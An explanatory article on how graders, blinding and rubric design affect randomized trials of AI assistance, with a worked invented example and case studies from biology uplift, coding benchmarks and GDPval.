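# Grading human work done with and without AI: blinding, grader reliability and adjudication in randomized trials

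## How graders can change the result of a trial

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures how access to an AI system affects people's work. Researchers give all participants the same task and randomly assign each person to one of two groups, or *arms*. Participants in the AI arm may use the system, and those in the control arm may not. Because assignment is random, the arms should differ at the start only by luck, so researchers can attribute to the AI any later difference that is too large for luck to explain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn largely from older experimental fields, defines such a trial as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. In AI policy, it is usually called a "human uplift study".

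*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, says that control groups commonly have basic internet access but no AI. It warns that search engines now contain AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a trial with this design. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in molecular biology, some with AI and some with only the internet. AI made no significant difference to how many completed the three core tasks.

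In many other trials, participants hand in a piece of work for grading, such as a plan, a diagnosis or a code change. This work is the *deliverable*, and the people who score it are the graders. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with suspected inherited heart-muscle disease, with or without help from an AI system called AMIE. Subspecialists graded the assessments and found fewer clinically significant errors and fewer important omissions in the AI-assisted ones. A trial's *endpoint* is the outcome that researchers choose, before seeing the data, to compare the arms. When the endpoint is a specialist's opinion of a colleague's work, the result depends on the specialist as well as the colleague.

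### Who can be blinded

*Blinding* means keeping someone from knowing which arm a participant or a deliverable belongs to. A drug trial can blind its patients with a dummy pill, but participants in a trial of AI assistance know whether they were allowed to use a chatbot. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) argues that placebo control is harder in studies of computer tools than in drug trials, partly because few people have neutral expectations of anything labelled AI.

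Sham AI can be convincing for some tools. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them in two of three rounds that AI was helping to steer it. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their measured pointing performance and their ratings of workload and usability did not change. A sample of 28 could easily miss a small effect, and earlier sham-AI results were mixed, according to the paper, with some studies finding faster reactions. An AI mouse is also easy to fake, but it is hard to imagine a sham chatbot that seems helpful with a plan while giving no help.

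The people who run these trials know the problem well. In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 practitioners they had approached for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Together, the interviewees had worked on 16 distinct studies, 15 of them randomized trials. The studies had a median of 110 participants and ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Biology was the most common subject. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and only one came from an AI company.

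One of the nine challenges that came out of the interviews was expectancy effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by what people believe about the AI rather than by what it can do. Paskov and colleagues write that blinding participants is "often infeasible" because using an AI system is explicit, conversational and central to the task. The interviewees discussed blinding the outcome assessors (here called graders) or the analysts, but only as a partial remedy. Paskov and colleagues class expectancy effects as a challenge that has precedents in older trials but that the standard remedies don't adequately address. The only one of their nine catalogued solutions that they link to expectancy effects is statistical analysis after the fact. The interviews record the concerns of experienced people and provide no estimate of how large expectancy effects are.

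Blinding the grader is only a partial remedy because it doesn't remove the participant's expectations. A participant who trusts the AI may work with more energy, or may stop checking things. Either way the plan itself changes, and a blinded grader who scores it accurately will carry that difference into the result. If a ministry wants to know what happens when its staff get access to a chatbot, the effects of their beliefs about chatbots belong in the result, but those effects distort the result for a laboratory that wants to know what its model contributes.

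Graders are easier to blind than participants because they start after the work is finished. They don't need to meet the participant or watch the work, and researchers can give them the deliverable without saying which arm it came from. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, notes in its handbook that researchers can often blind assessors when they cannot blind participants. Trials of AI assistance already do this. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a field experiment on university homework, teaching assistants could see when they had received an AI draft of their feedback. The experts who later judged the feedback did not know which version came from which condition, and saw each pair in random order.

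The same handbook explains when this precaution earns its cost. Knowing the treatment will not usually sway an observer who records a death or the result of an automated test. It may well sway one who has to interpret an X-ray. A mark out of ten for a plan belongs with the X-ray. (Code that either passes a fixed set of tests or fails them is closer to the death certificate.)

### What a score is made of

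A grader's score for one deliverable is the sum of four parts:

$$Y = Q + S + E + D$$

*Q* is the unobserved true quality of the deliverable, the mark that a perfect assessment would give it on the trial's intended scale.

*S* is the grader's *severity*, the tendency to score everything lower or higher than other graders do. It is negative for a harsh grader and positive for a lenient one.

*E* is random error, which occurs when, for example, the grader is tired, skips a paragraph or takes an unusual view of this plan. Such errors are unrelated to the arm and average out to zero over many deliverables.

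*D* is *differential error*, meaning error that differs between the arms. A grader who marks a plan down because they suspect AI wrote it adds a negative *D* to the AI arm's scores and nothing to the control arm's.

To estimate the effect of AI, researchers subtract the control arm's average score from the AI arm's. Over many repetitions of the trial, this difference averages to the true gain plus the difference in *D*. Severity cancels out of that average if researchers assign deliverables to graders at random. If a single harsh grader scores everything, severity cancels exactly because it lowers both arms' scores by the same amount.

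Random error therefore makes a trial's result less precise, while differential error biases it. An older edition of the Cochrane handbook explains that if the same study were run many times, imprecision would make the answers vary from run to run, and bias would make them wrong on average.

### An invented trial

A worked example with fixed numbers makes the sizes easier to judge. The trial is invented. It has 80 participants, 40 in each arm, and each participant writes one plan, which a grader scores from 0 to 10. The true gain from AI is 0.6 points. Within each arm the scores vary for three reasons:

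| Source of variation within an arm | Variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True quality of the plans | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Severity of the graders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Remaining error | 1.75 | 1.32 |
| Total | 4.25 | 2.06 |

Suppose for now that every plan goes to a different grader, picked at random, and that there is no differential error. The standard error of the estimated gain, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is then

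$$\sqrt{\frac{4.25}{40} + \frac{4.25}{40}} \approx 0.46 \text{ points}$$

If the graders measured true quality without error, only the 2.25 would contribute to the standard error, which would be 0.34. This invented trial would still be rather small for a gain of 0.6, because people differ a good deal in how well they write plans. With these imperfect graders, the estimate would land between −0.3 and 1.5 in about 95% of repetitions, and roughly one repetition in ten would show the AI arm doing worse than the control arm, compared with one in 27 with perfect grading. To reduce the standard error to 0.34 with these graders, the researchers would need about 151 participants instead of 80.

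Random measurement error makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, but the estimate is still right on average. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, using simulations based on a real trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, where the supplement raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. They simulated 50,000 trials with 54 women per arm. Without measurement error, about 20% of the trials missed the effect. With random error added to the readings, 38% missed it, but the average estimate stayed close to 6.9.

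The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues randomized 50 physicians to work through clinical cases with or without GPT-4, now an old model. Blinded experts scored the answers. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Readers cannot tell from the interval alone how much of its width comes from differences between physicians and how much from the experts' scoring.

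Now let the graders of the invented trial recognise AI-assisted plans and favour them by 0.4 points. The figure is invented too, but it is not wild. It comes to about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores, and Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, cite a gap of that size between unblinded and blinded assessment in medical trials. The average estimate moves from 0.6 to 1.0. Recruiting more people does not bring it back:

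| Participants in the invented trial | Standard error | Where 95% of estimates fall, no differential error | Where 95% of estimates fall, AI arm favoured by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.46 | −0.30 to 1.50 | 0.10 to 1.90 |
| 320 | 0.23 | 0.15 to 1.05 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 1,280 | 0.12 | 0.37 to 0.83 | 0.77 to 1.23 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

With 80 participants, the bias is smaller than the noise, and the true gain of 0.6 is still well inside the range. With 1,280, the true gain is outside the range, so a bigger trial only makes the researchers more confident in the wrong number. Adding graders for each plan would not help either if they all had the same preference, because averaging reduces the effects of severity and random error but not of a shared preference. If graders had the opposite preference and took 0.6 points off every AI-assisted plan, they would hide the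 gain entirely.

Small distortions can change a trial's result because they act on the whole score, not just on the gain. In another simulation, Nab and colleagues made the instrument read 5% too high, but only in the group that took iron. Haemoglobin without the supplement was about 120, so the error added 6 to the difference between the arms and inflated the true effect of 6.9 to about 7.2. The average estimate was 13.3, nearly double the true effect. When iron had no effect, 48% of the simulated trials still found one. When it did have an effect, almost all the trials detected it, so the faulty measurement would have looked unusually sensitive. The same 5% error in both arms moved the estimate only from 6.9 to 7.2.

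Ordinary differences in severity between graders become differential error when researchers divide the work badly, even if no grader has an opinion about AI. Suppose one grader in the invented trial scores all the AI plans and is lenient by one standard deviation, while another scores all the control plans and is harsh by the same amount. Their scores for plans of equal quality would differ by a full point, which is more than the true gain.

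Graders can bias a trial's result even when blinding is perfect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or sheer length. If graders reward polish that the trial never meant to measure, the AI arm's scores rise even when graders don't know which arm they are reading. Cochrane gives a related example from medicine, in which a drug that causes headaches leads to more brain scans, and the scans find more symptomless tumours, though the drug causes none. Similarly, a long AI-assisted plan may give a careful grader more sentences in which to find a mistake, which would lower the AI arm's scores.

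If graders add 0.4 points to every plan in one arm, the spread of scores within that arm does not change, so neither do the standard error and the width of the confidence interval. Kappa and the intraclass correlation, the usual measures of agreement between graders, do not reveal the shift either, because two graders who favour AI-assisted plans by the same amount agree as well as they did before. To detect it, researchers need information from outside the scores, such as a record of what the graders believed about each plan, or a set of plans whose quality the researchers have established by a better method.

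## Turning a plan, protocol or piece of code into a score

How much a grader's severity, mistakes and opinions about AI can affect a score depends on what researchers ask the grader to decide. Researchers can choose from six main methods or combine them.

| Method | What the grader sees | What the grader has to judge | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or automated measurement | A reading, a finishing time or a test result | Almost nothing | The measurement covers only part of the work |
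| Answer key | The participant's answer and the correct one | Whether they match | The key is wrong, or participants find the answers online |
| Checklist of items | The deliverable and a list of things it should contain | Whether each item is there | Good work that the list's writer did not foresee earns nothing |
| List of critical errors | The deliverable and a list of serious faults | Whether each fault is there, and whether it is bad enough to count | Nearly every deliverable has a fault, so the arms tie |
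| Overall rating | The deliverable and a scale | How good the whole thing is | Graders use the scale differently and reward polish |
| Choice between two deliverables | Two deliverables for the same task | Which is better | A narrow win counts as much as a rout |

### Measurements and answer keys

With a physical endpoint, such as whether novices in the eight-week laboratory trial completed their tasks, people do most of the judging in advance, when they decide what counts as completion. Time is another common measurement. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized experiment in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 published papers by re-running the code, with or without an AI agent. The agent cut completion time by more than half. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour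 limit unfinished, and their full times are unknown. All the sessions with an agent finished.

Graders have a little more to do when they use an answer key. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used keys for most of the endpoints in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which compared biology novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The study was not a pure randomized trial, because 47 people worked in one condition each and another ten alternated between the two. In three of the eight sets of questions, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question exactly right and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements, compared with 1 in 4 on an ordinary four-option question.

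All-or-nothing scoring gives a nearly correct answer the same zero as a blank one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. If the key is A, C and D, and the participant picks A, C and E, the answer scores zero but needs only two changes. The AI arm did better on both measures. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, average scores were 28% with AI and 5% without.

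Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

Grading against an answer key keeps writing style from affecting scores. Participants with AI wrote free-text responses that were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear than those of participants without it, but a grader matching selections to a key can ignore these differences. The team also withheld the unpublished answers from the researchers who dealt with participants, so those researchers could not steer anyone towards them. The team had less control over published questions. A few participants found some of these in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on one set early.

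An answer key can also be wrong. When Nadgir and colleagues re-examined a 45-task benchmark of the same reproduction work, they found 15 errors, including wrong answers in the key, malformed questions, grading mistakes and impossible tasks. They also found that 20 tasks allowed a shortcut. Most of these problems had been hard to notice earlier because weaker AI agents never got far enough for them to matter. In a trial, only people who reach the right answer lose marks to a wrong key, so the better arm loses more marks and the difference between the arms shrinks.

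### Code that passes its tests

Code is usually scored automatically with tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. Tests are fast and their results don't depend on who wrote the code, but somebody has to write them well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks. Experienced engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by AI agents under human supervision flagged 200. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct code failed, while others checked so little that incomplete code passed.

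Tests that check details the task doesn't state can favour AI in particular. OpenAI had already stopped reporting results on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had the extra information the tests required. In a trial, an AI assistant with that advantage would raise the AI arm's scores without helping anyone on a new problem.

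Even good tests leave out much of what a software project needs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average, came from METR's earlier trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. About 38% (±19 percentage points) of the agent's attempts passed the original developers' tests. METR staff then read 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

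Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the developers had spent on the whole task. The estimates are rough, the sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written code.

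A larger study fixed several of these weaknesses. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written PRs (proposed code changes). Maintainers decide what goes into a project. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI, although it notes that coding style could have given some away. The maintainers accepted or rejected each change and gave a main reason for each rejection: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor.

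METR also measured the maintainers' own inconsistency. It slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted in real life, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then treated 68% as full marks:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{share of AI changes accepted}}{0.68}$$

An AI model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Averaged over five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

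The correction is sensible, but it is exact only if maintainers sometimes reject good changes and never accept bad ones. If they also accepted a tenth of the bad ones, a raw rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes were good, not 50%. The correction could also err in the other direction. The human changes are part of each project's history, so a maintainer might have recognised them, which would raise the 68% and make the AI changes look worse than they are. The 68% is also based on only 47 changes, which gives it a margin of about 13 points either way, so the adjusted 50% could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

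The 24-point gap is too large for these doubts to explain fully, and it matters for forecasts. METR often summarises a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study though now an old one, that length was about 50 minutes when tests were used to grade the work and 8 minutes when maintainers graded it.

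In both METR studies, the AI worked alone and had a single attempt. A person in the AI arm of a trial can tidy up the code before submitting it, so the gap may be much smaller there, but counting only passed tests would not show whether it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of endpoint, which covers only the part of the work that AI makes easier, as a threat to validity.

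### Checklists and critical errors

METR's 2025 review also used a critical-error list. The reviewers gave each change a 0 or a 1 for five faults (wrong core function, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other poor code) and counted it as complete only if it had none. This suits work that a single serious fault makes unusable, but it can miss differences between two arms. All 15 changes had at least three of the faults, so all failed. In a trial scored this way, both arms could score zero even if one arm's code needed ten minutes of repair and the other's needed an hour. The number of faults or the estimated repair time would show the difference.

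A checklist gives credit for what is present, which spreads the scores out more, but its criteria may not match the task. In one long virology exercise run by Zhang and colleagues, graders scored the work against written criteria, but the instructions for human participants accidentally left out a section that accounted for three of the ten criteria in one part. The team scored people on the other seven and AI models on all ten, so the two sets of scores are not quite comparable. The control and AI arms could still be compared because both had used the same faulty instructions, and their scores did not differ significantly (58% for the control arm and 53% for the AI arm).

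A checklist also gives every item the same weight unless its writer assigns different weights. A plan that lists a contact person but leaves out the backup could tie with one that does the opposite. Many rubrics therefore need both a checklist for general quality and a short list of errors that cap the score regardless of the other points earned.

### Overall ratings

An overall rating is a single number. It is quick to give and can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list, such as whether the parts of a plan fit together. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, used ratings in an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4. Business students rated answers to a product-development task from 1 to 10 on creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness, with a written description for each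 pair of marks.

Those descriptions still leave much to the grader's judgement. An answer that evaluates information "adequately" scores 5 or 6 for analysis, one that does so "effectively" scores 7 or 8, and "highly effectively" earns 9 or 10. Two careful graders can draw those boundaries in different places, which makes one more severe than the other. The researchers told graders to judge quality, not length. But an answer also had to identify problems "comprehensively" to reach 7, and longer answers usually look more comprehensive.

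Other consultants worked on a business case with one right answer. Graders recorded whether each recommendation was correct and separately rated its coherence. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that AI raised the coherence ratings even when the answer was wrong. With only those ratings, the researchers would have counted coherent but wrong advice as a benefit of AI.

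### Choosing between two deliverables

Many people find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to give either one a mark. The best-known use of pairwise comparison in AI evaluation is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, September 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task took an expert about seven hours, and many involved spreadsheets, slides or drawings as well as text.

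For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, people from the relevant occupation compared the work of AI models with that of a human professional. Each grader saw the original request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in detail. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time at an hour each. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

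Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For two graders who gave the same attempt the scores $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

A pair of graders scores 1 if both pick the same winner, 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. The average was 70.8%, only 20.8 points above what two people tossing coins would get. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Chance explains some of that higher agreement. If a model loses seven comparisons in eight, two graders who choose at random in those proportions will agree 78% of the time.

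The expert graders were only partly blinded. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change style or content, and according to the paper, the graders may have been able to infer where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much better one piece of work is than another. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine tasks that had all counted equally as losses for GPT-5. Most often, these experts found its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In another 23%, the new expert preferred the model's work.

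GDPval compares AI models with people. It did not randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI, so it is not a trial of AI assistance. A model that beats a professional 40% of the time might improve that professional's work a lot or not at all.

The method transfers easily to a trial, however. Researchers can pair each plan from the AI arm with one from the control arm, so that a win rate of 50% means no difference. In the invented trial from the first section, assuming that quality and errors follow bell curves, the AI-assisted plan would win 61% of the pairs with perfect grading and 58% with the imperfect graders. Differences in severity cancel out because the same grader judges both plans. A shared preference for AI-assisted work would still bias the result, raising the win rate from 58% to 64% if it adds 0.4 points, as before.

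### How length and fluency raise scores

Longer work is often better work, so a correlation between length and marks doesn't show that graders reward length itself. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, separated length from quality with a randomized trial at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews of submitted papers without adding anything useful, by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and turning the headings into introductory sentences. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Then 458 people who had reviewed or overseen reviews for the conference each judged either the original or the padded version of one review.

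The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, about 9% of the distance from bottom to top. The same share of the invented trial's scale would be 0.9 points, more than the true gain of 0.6. Few AI-assisted plans will be three times as long as the others, so the effect of length would probably be smaller than 0.9 points, but it could still distort the result.

The trial also shows that splitting a rating into criteria isn't enough to stop padding from raising scores. Evaluators scored four criteria on a five-point scale, and padding raised all four: understanding by 0.25, support for claims by 0.31, constructiveness by 0.37 and coverage by 0.83. Coverage rose most even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. The criterion was whether the review covered "all the required aspects", but it didn't list them, and evaluators may have judged coverage by length instead.

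Narrower questions seem to help. In *WarrantScore* (2026), experts again preferred lengthened reviews to the originals, but automated measures, including some based on whether a review backs its claims with evidence, tended to rank good reviews above bad ones regardless of word count. Only software has applied those measures so far, so it is unclear whether human graders would do as well with the same question.

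Appearance, like length, can affect a score. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the GDPval team instructed it to check the layout and correctness of its files. Because the instructions covered both, appearance may account for only part of the rise.

How much presentation should count depends on the task. A clear layout is part of the job in a report for a client, but it hardly matters in a plan that only its author will follow. Researchers can decide beforehand what share of the marks presentation deserves and score it as a separate item, so that it is less likely to affect the marks for everything else. A word limit for both arms also helps.

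### Making a vague criterion checkable

Suppose that participants in a trial write a plan for moving a public library's catalogue to a new computer, and the rubric asks: "How well does the plan protect the data? (0 to 10)". The example is invented. A grader has to decide what protection involves, how much of it is enough and what a 6 looks like. A checkable version puts those decisions in writing before anyone reads a plan:

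| Item (1 point each) | Earns the point | Does not earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A full copy of the catalogue before the first change | "We will follow backup best practice" |
| Proof that the backup works | Restoring the copy on another machine | Making a second copy |
| Check after the move | Comparing the number of records, or a stated sample of them, in the old and new systems | "Verify data integrity" |
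| Condition for turning back | A stated result or time at which staff return to the old system | "Roll back if necessary" |
| Responsibility | A named role that makes that decision | "The team will monitor progress" |

One critical error sits beside the list: if the plan erases the old catalogue before the check, the whole criterion scores zero.

Suppose one participant writes, "Robust, multi-layered safeguards will ensure the integrity and availability of all catalogue data throughout every phase of the migration," and another writes, "Copy everything Friday night, restore it on the spare laptop, and don't start unless all 41,200 records are there." A tired grader using the original scale could easily prefer the first because it sounds professional and the second is blunt. Under the new rubric, the first earns no points and the second earns two, and repeating either sentence would add no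 points.

The checkable version can mark down a good plan that uses a method not on the list. A participant might propose running both systems side by side for a month, which could protect the data better than anything on the list and would still lose the points for backup. OpenAI found the same fault in overly strict tests, which failed correct code because it took an unexpected route. Graders need a rule for such cases, such as giving the point to a different method if it guards against the same loss, and they need to apply it without knowing which arm the plan came from. Applying that rule takes some judgement, but much less than scoring the plan on a scale from 0 to 10.

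Researchers can find many of these gaps by trying the rubric on practice plans before the trial. The practice set should include some very good plans, because the errors in the reproduction benchmark became apparent only when the agents were strong enough to encounter them.

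## Keeping graders from knowing the arm

Even with a checkable rubric, a grader who knows which plans are AI-assisted may judge them differently. Graders who aren't told the arm can still learn it from a file name, an upload time or a conversation in a corridor. Researchers have to block each of these sources from when a participant submits a plan until the score is final.

### From submission to score

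The first step is to replace each participant's name with a random code, such as KTVR, because a grader may recognise a name. Ordinary participant numbers can also reveal the arm, because if researchers number people arm by arm, a grader who learns the arm of number 17 can guess the arm of number 18. When people submit several deliverables, each one needs its own code, so that a grader who learns the arm of one can't link it to the others. It also helps if one person keeps the list linking codes to participants and another keeps the list linking participants to arms, since a grader would need both lists to work out which arm a deliverable came from.

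Next, someone copies every deliverable from both arms into the same blank template and follows written rules to delete traces that could reveal the arm. Word processors often store the author's name and the total editing time, and a ten-page plan with four minutes of editing probably came from a chatbot. Code change histories can show AI use more directly, because some coding agents list themselves as co-authors. In the text itself, a participant may paste in a chatbot's closing offer to shorten the plan, or a link with the chatbot's name in its address. Control participants leave traces too, for instance by apologising for what they couldn't find with a search engine.

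Those rules need care because deleting a trace of AI use can also improve the work. A client would notice a chatbot's leftover offer of further help and think less of the plan. If presentation earns marks, someone who isn't grading can record such leftovers as a separate item before deleting them. Cleaning doesn't change the wording or style, which can also suggest AI use. The next section covers these.

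Researchers can keep some clues about the arm from graders by asking participants not to reveal it. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. Researchers in 27 of them described how they had kept assessors blinded, and 16 of those teams had tried to stop participants from revealing their treatment, usually by asking them not to mention it and repeating the request at each assessment. One team had a separate, unblinded researcher collect the one measure that would have revealed the treatment. In a trial of AI assistance, researchers can likewise use a separate form, which graders never see, to ask participants which tools they used.

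The person who collects and cleans the files will learn or guess many of the arms, so they shouldn't grade, train the graders or analyse the scores. Since graders get the files from this person, they don't need access to the folder where participants upload their work, where account names, upload times and earlier drafts could reveal the arm.

Graders can also pick up clues about the arm from the order in which plans arrive. If people with AI finish sooner, most of the early plans will be theirs. In the invented trial, the researchers could wait for all 80 plans, shuffle them and send them out in batches that contain both arms. Shuffling also helps because graders may become stricter or more lenient as they work through a pile. If they scored one arm first, that drift would cause differential error.

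Graders should also work apart from the staff who run the trial, because those staff know the participants and may talk about them. The teams in O'Keeffe's review put assessors and therapists in different places, or had assessors leave meetings before the discussion turned to treatment. When an assessor found out a patient's treatment anyway, some teams gave that patient's later assessments to someone else. Replacing a grader is easier with written work, because researchers can discard the first score and send the same plan to someone new.

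Researchers can also withhold the trial's purpose from graders. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 groups that researchers can blind, from participants to the writers of the final paper, and notes that assessors needn't know what a trial is for. A grader told only that there are 80 plans to mark has less reason to look for signs of AI.

The last step is to keep the codes sealed until graders have submitted their final scores and the researchers have fixed their analysis plan. Otherwise an analyst could see which pass mark, exclusion or statistical test makes AI look better, and might favour it without meaning to.

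### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues took most of these steps in the eight-week laboratory trial from the first section, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). An independent statistician randomly assigned the 153 novices, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, and loaded the assignments into a database that hid them from the staff.

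The two arms worked in separate spaces, so anyone who saw a participant at work could have learned which arm that person was in. Each participant had a pseudonym for everyday use, such as "Wise Wolf", and a secret code for submitting samples, such as WZQZ. Staff who learned that Wise Wolf had AI still could not tell which samples were Wise Wolf's.

Two coordinators who knew the arm assignments collected and delivered the samples. They had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data. The team mixed samples from both arms into batches before assessing them, so that timing would not reveal the arm. It could have done so in one of the three core tasks, where the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average.

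Instruments measured most of the results, and each task had numerical thresholds for success, so the endpoints left little room for opinion. But for some tasks, staff checked results that participants had submitted, and a checker who knows the arm can examine one arm's results more closely than the other's. Laboratory samples have no prose style, so the team didn't have to disguise it, which is the hardest part of blinding a written plan.

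The team made two changes before learning who was in which arm. After the study ended, they lowered the threshold for success in one core task to a fifth of the original. They said the original threshold didn't fit the small amounts of material they had given participants, and they matched the new one to what their own staff could achieve. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers, because so few people had completed the core tasks.

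Changing a threshold after data collection would look suspicious if the team had known the arms. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so two more successes with AI would have put that arm ahead. The blinded team could not choose a threshold for its effect on that comparison. Blinding doesn't show that the new threshold was right, but readers can judge that from the team's stated reasons.

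A blinded committee of three independent people also decided who had followed the protocol closely enough to be included in a separate analysis, using attendance logs and completion times. In one core task, 69% of the full AI arm and 55% of the full control arm succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people the committee included, the figures were 80% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). If the committee had known the arms, it could have influenced this result through its choice of whom to include.

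The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because with so few completions the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate uses more of the data, but they chose the analysis after seeing the data, which may have influenced their choice. The trial is also weak evidence about current AI models, since the ones it tested dated from mid-2025.

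### How often researchers blind assessors

Blinding the outcome assessor, the clinical counterpart of a grader, is most useful in an open trial, where patients or staff know who received which treatment. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 258 trials published in four major medical journals in 2010. Of these, 125 were open trials with a main outcome that somebody had to assess. Trial researchers reported blinded assessment in only 33 of them (26%), and in 64 (51%) they didn't mention whether the assessors were blinded.

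The type of outcome made little difference. Blinding was about as common for instrument readings (30%) as for ratings (24%), although ratings need it more. The choice of assessor mattered far more:

| Who assessed the outcome | Open trials with blinded assessment |
|---|---|
| Independent assessor | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Doctor or carer | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| The patient | 1 of 22 (5%) |

In a trial of AI assistance, nearly every grader can be an independent assessor.

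The figures look better in O'Keeffe's review of more recent trials, from 2023 and 2024, where 44 of the 52 teams (85%) reported blinded assessors. But half of the trials relied only on questionnaires that patients filled in about themselves. Blinding the person who hands out such a questionnaire is worth doing, but the patient still makes the judgement and usually knows the treatment. The 18 trials in which an assessor did the rating are closer to graded work. All 18 teams reported blinding, though five didn't explain how they had maintained it. Both reviews cover only prestigious journals, and they differ in date and subject, so they don't show that practice has improved across medicine.

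### When assessors know the treatment

The most direct way to test whether knowing the arm affects assessors' judgments is to have two assessors judge the same patients, one blinded and one not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) includes trials that did this for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient had improved.

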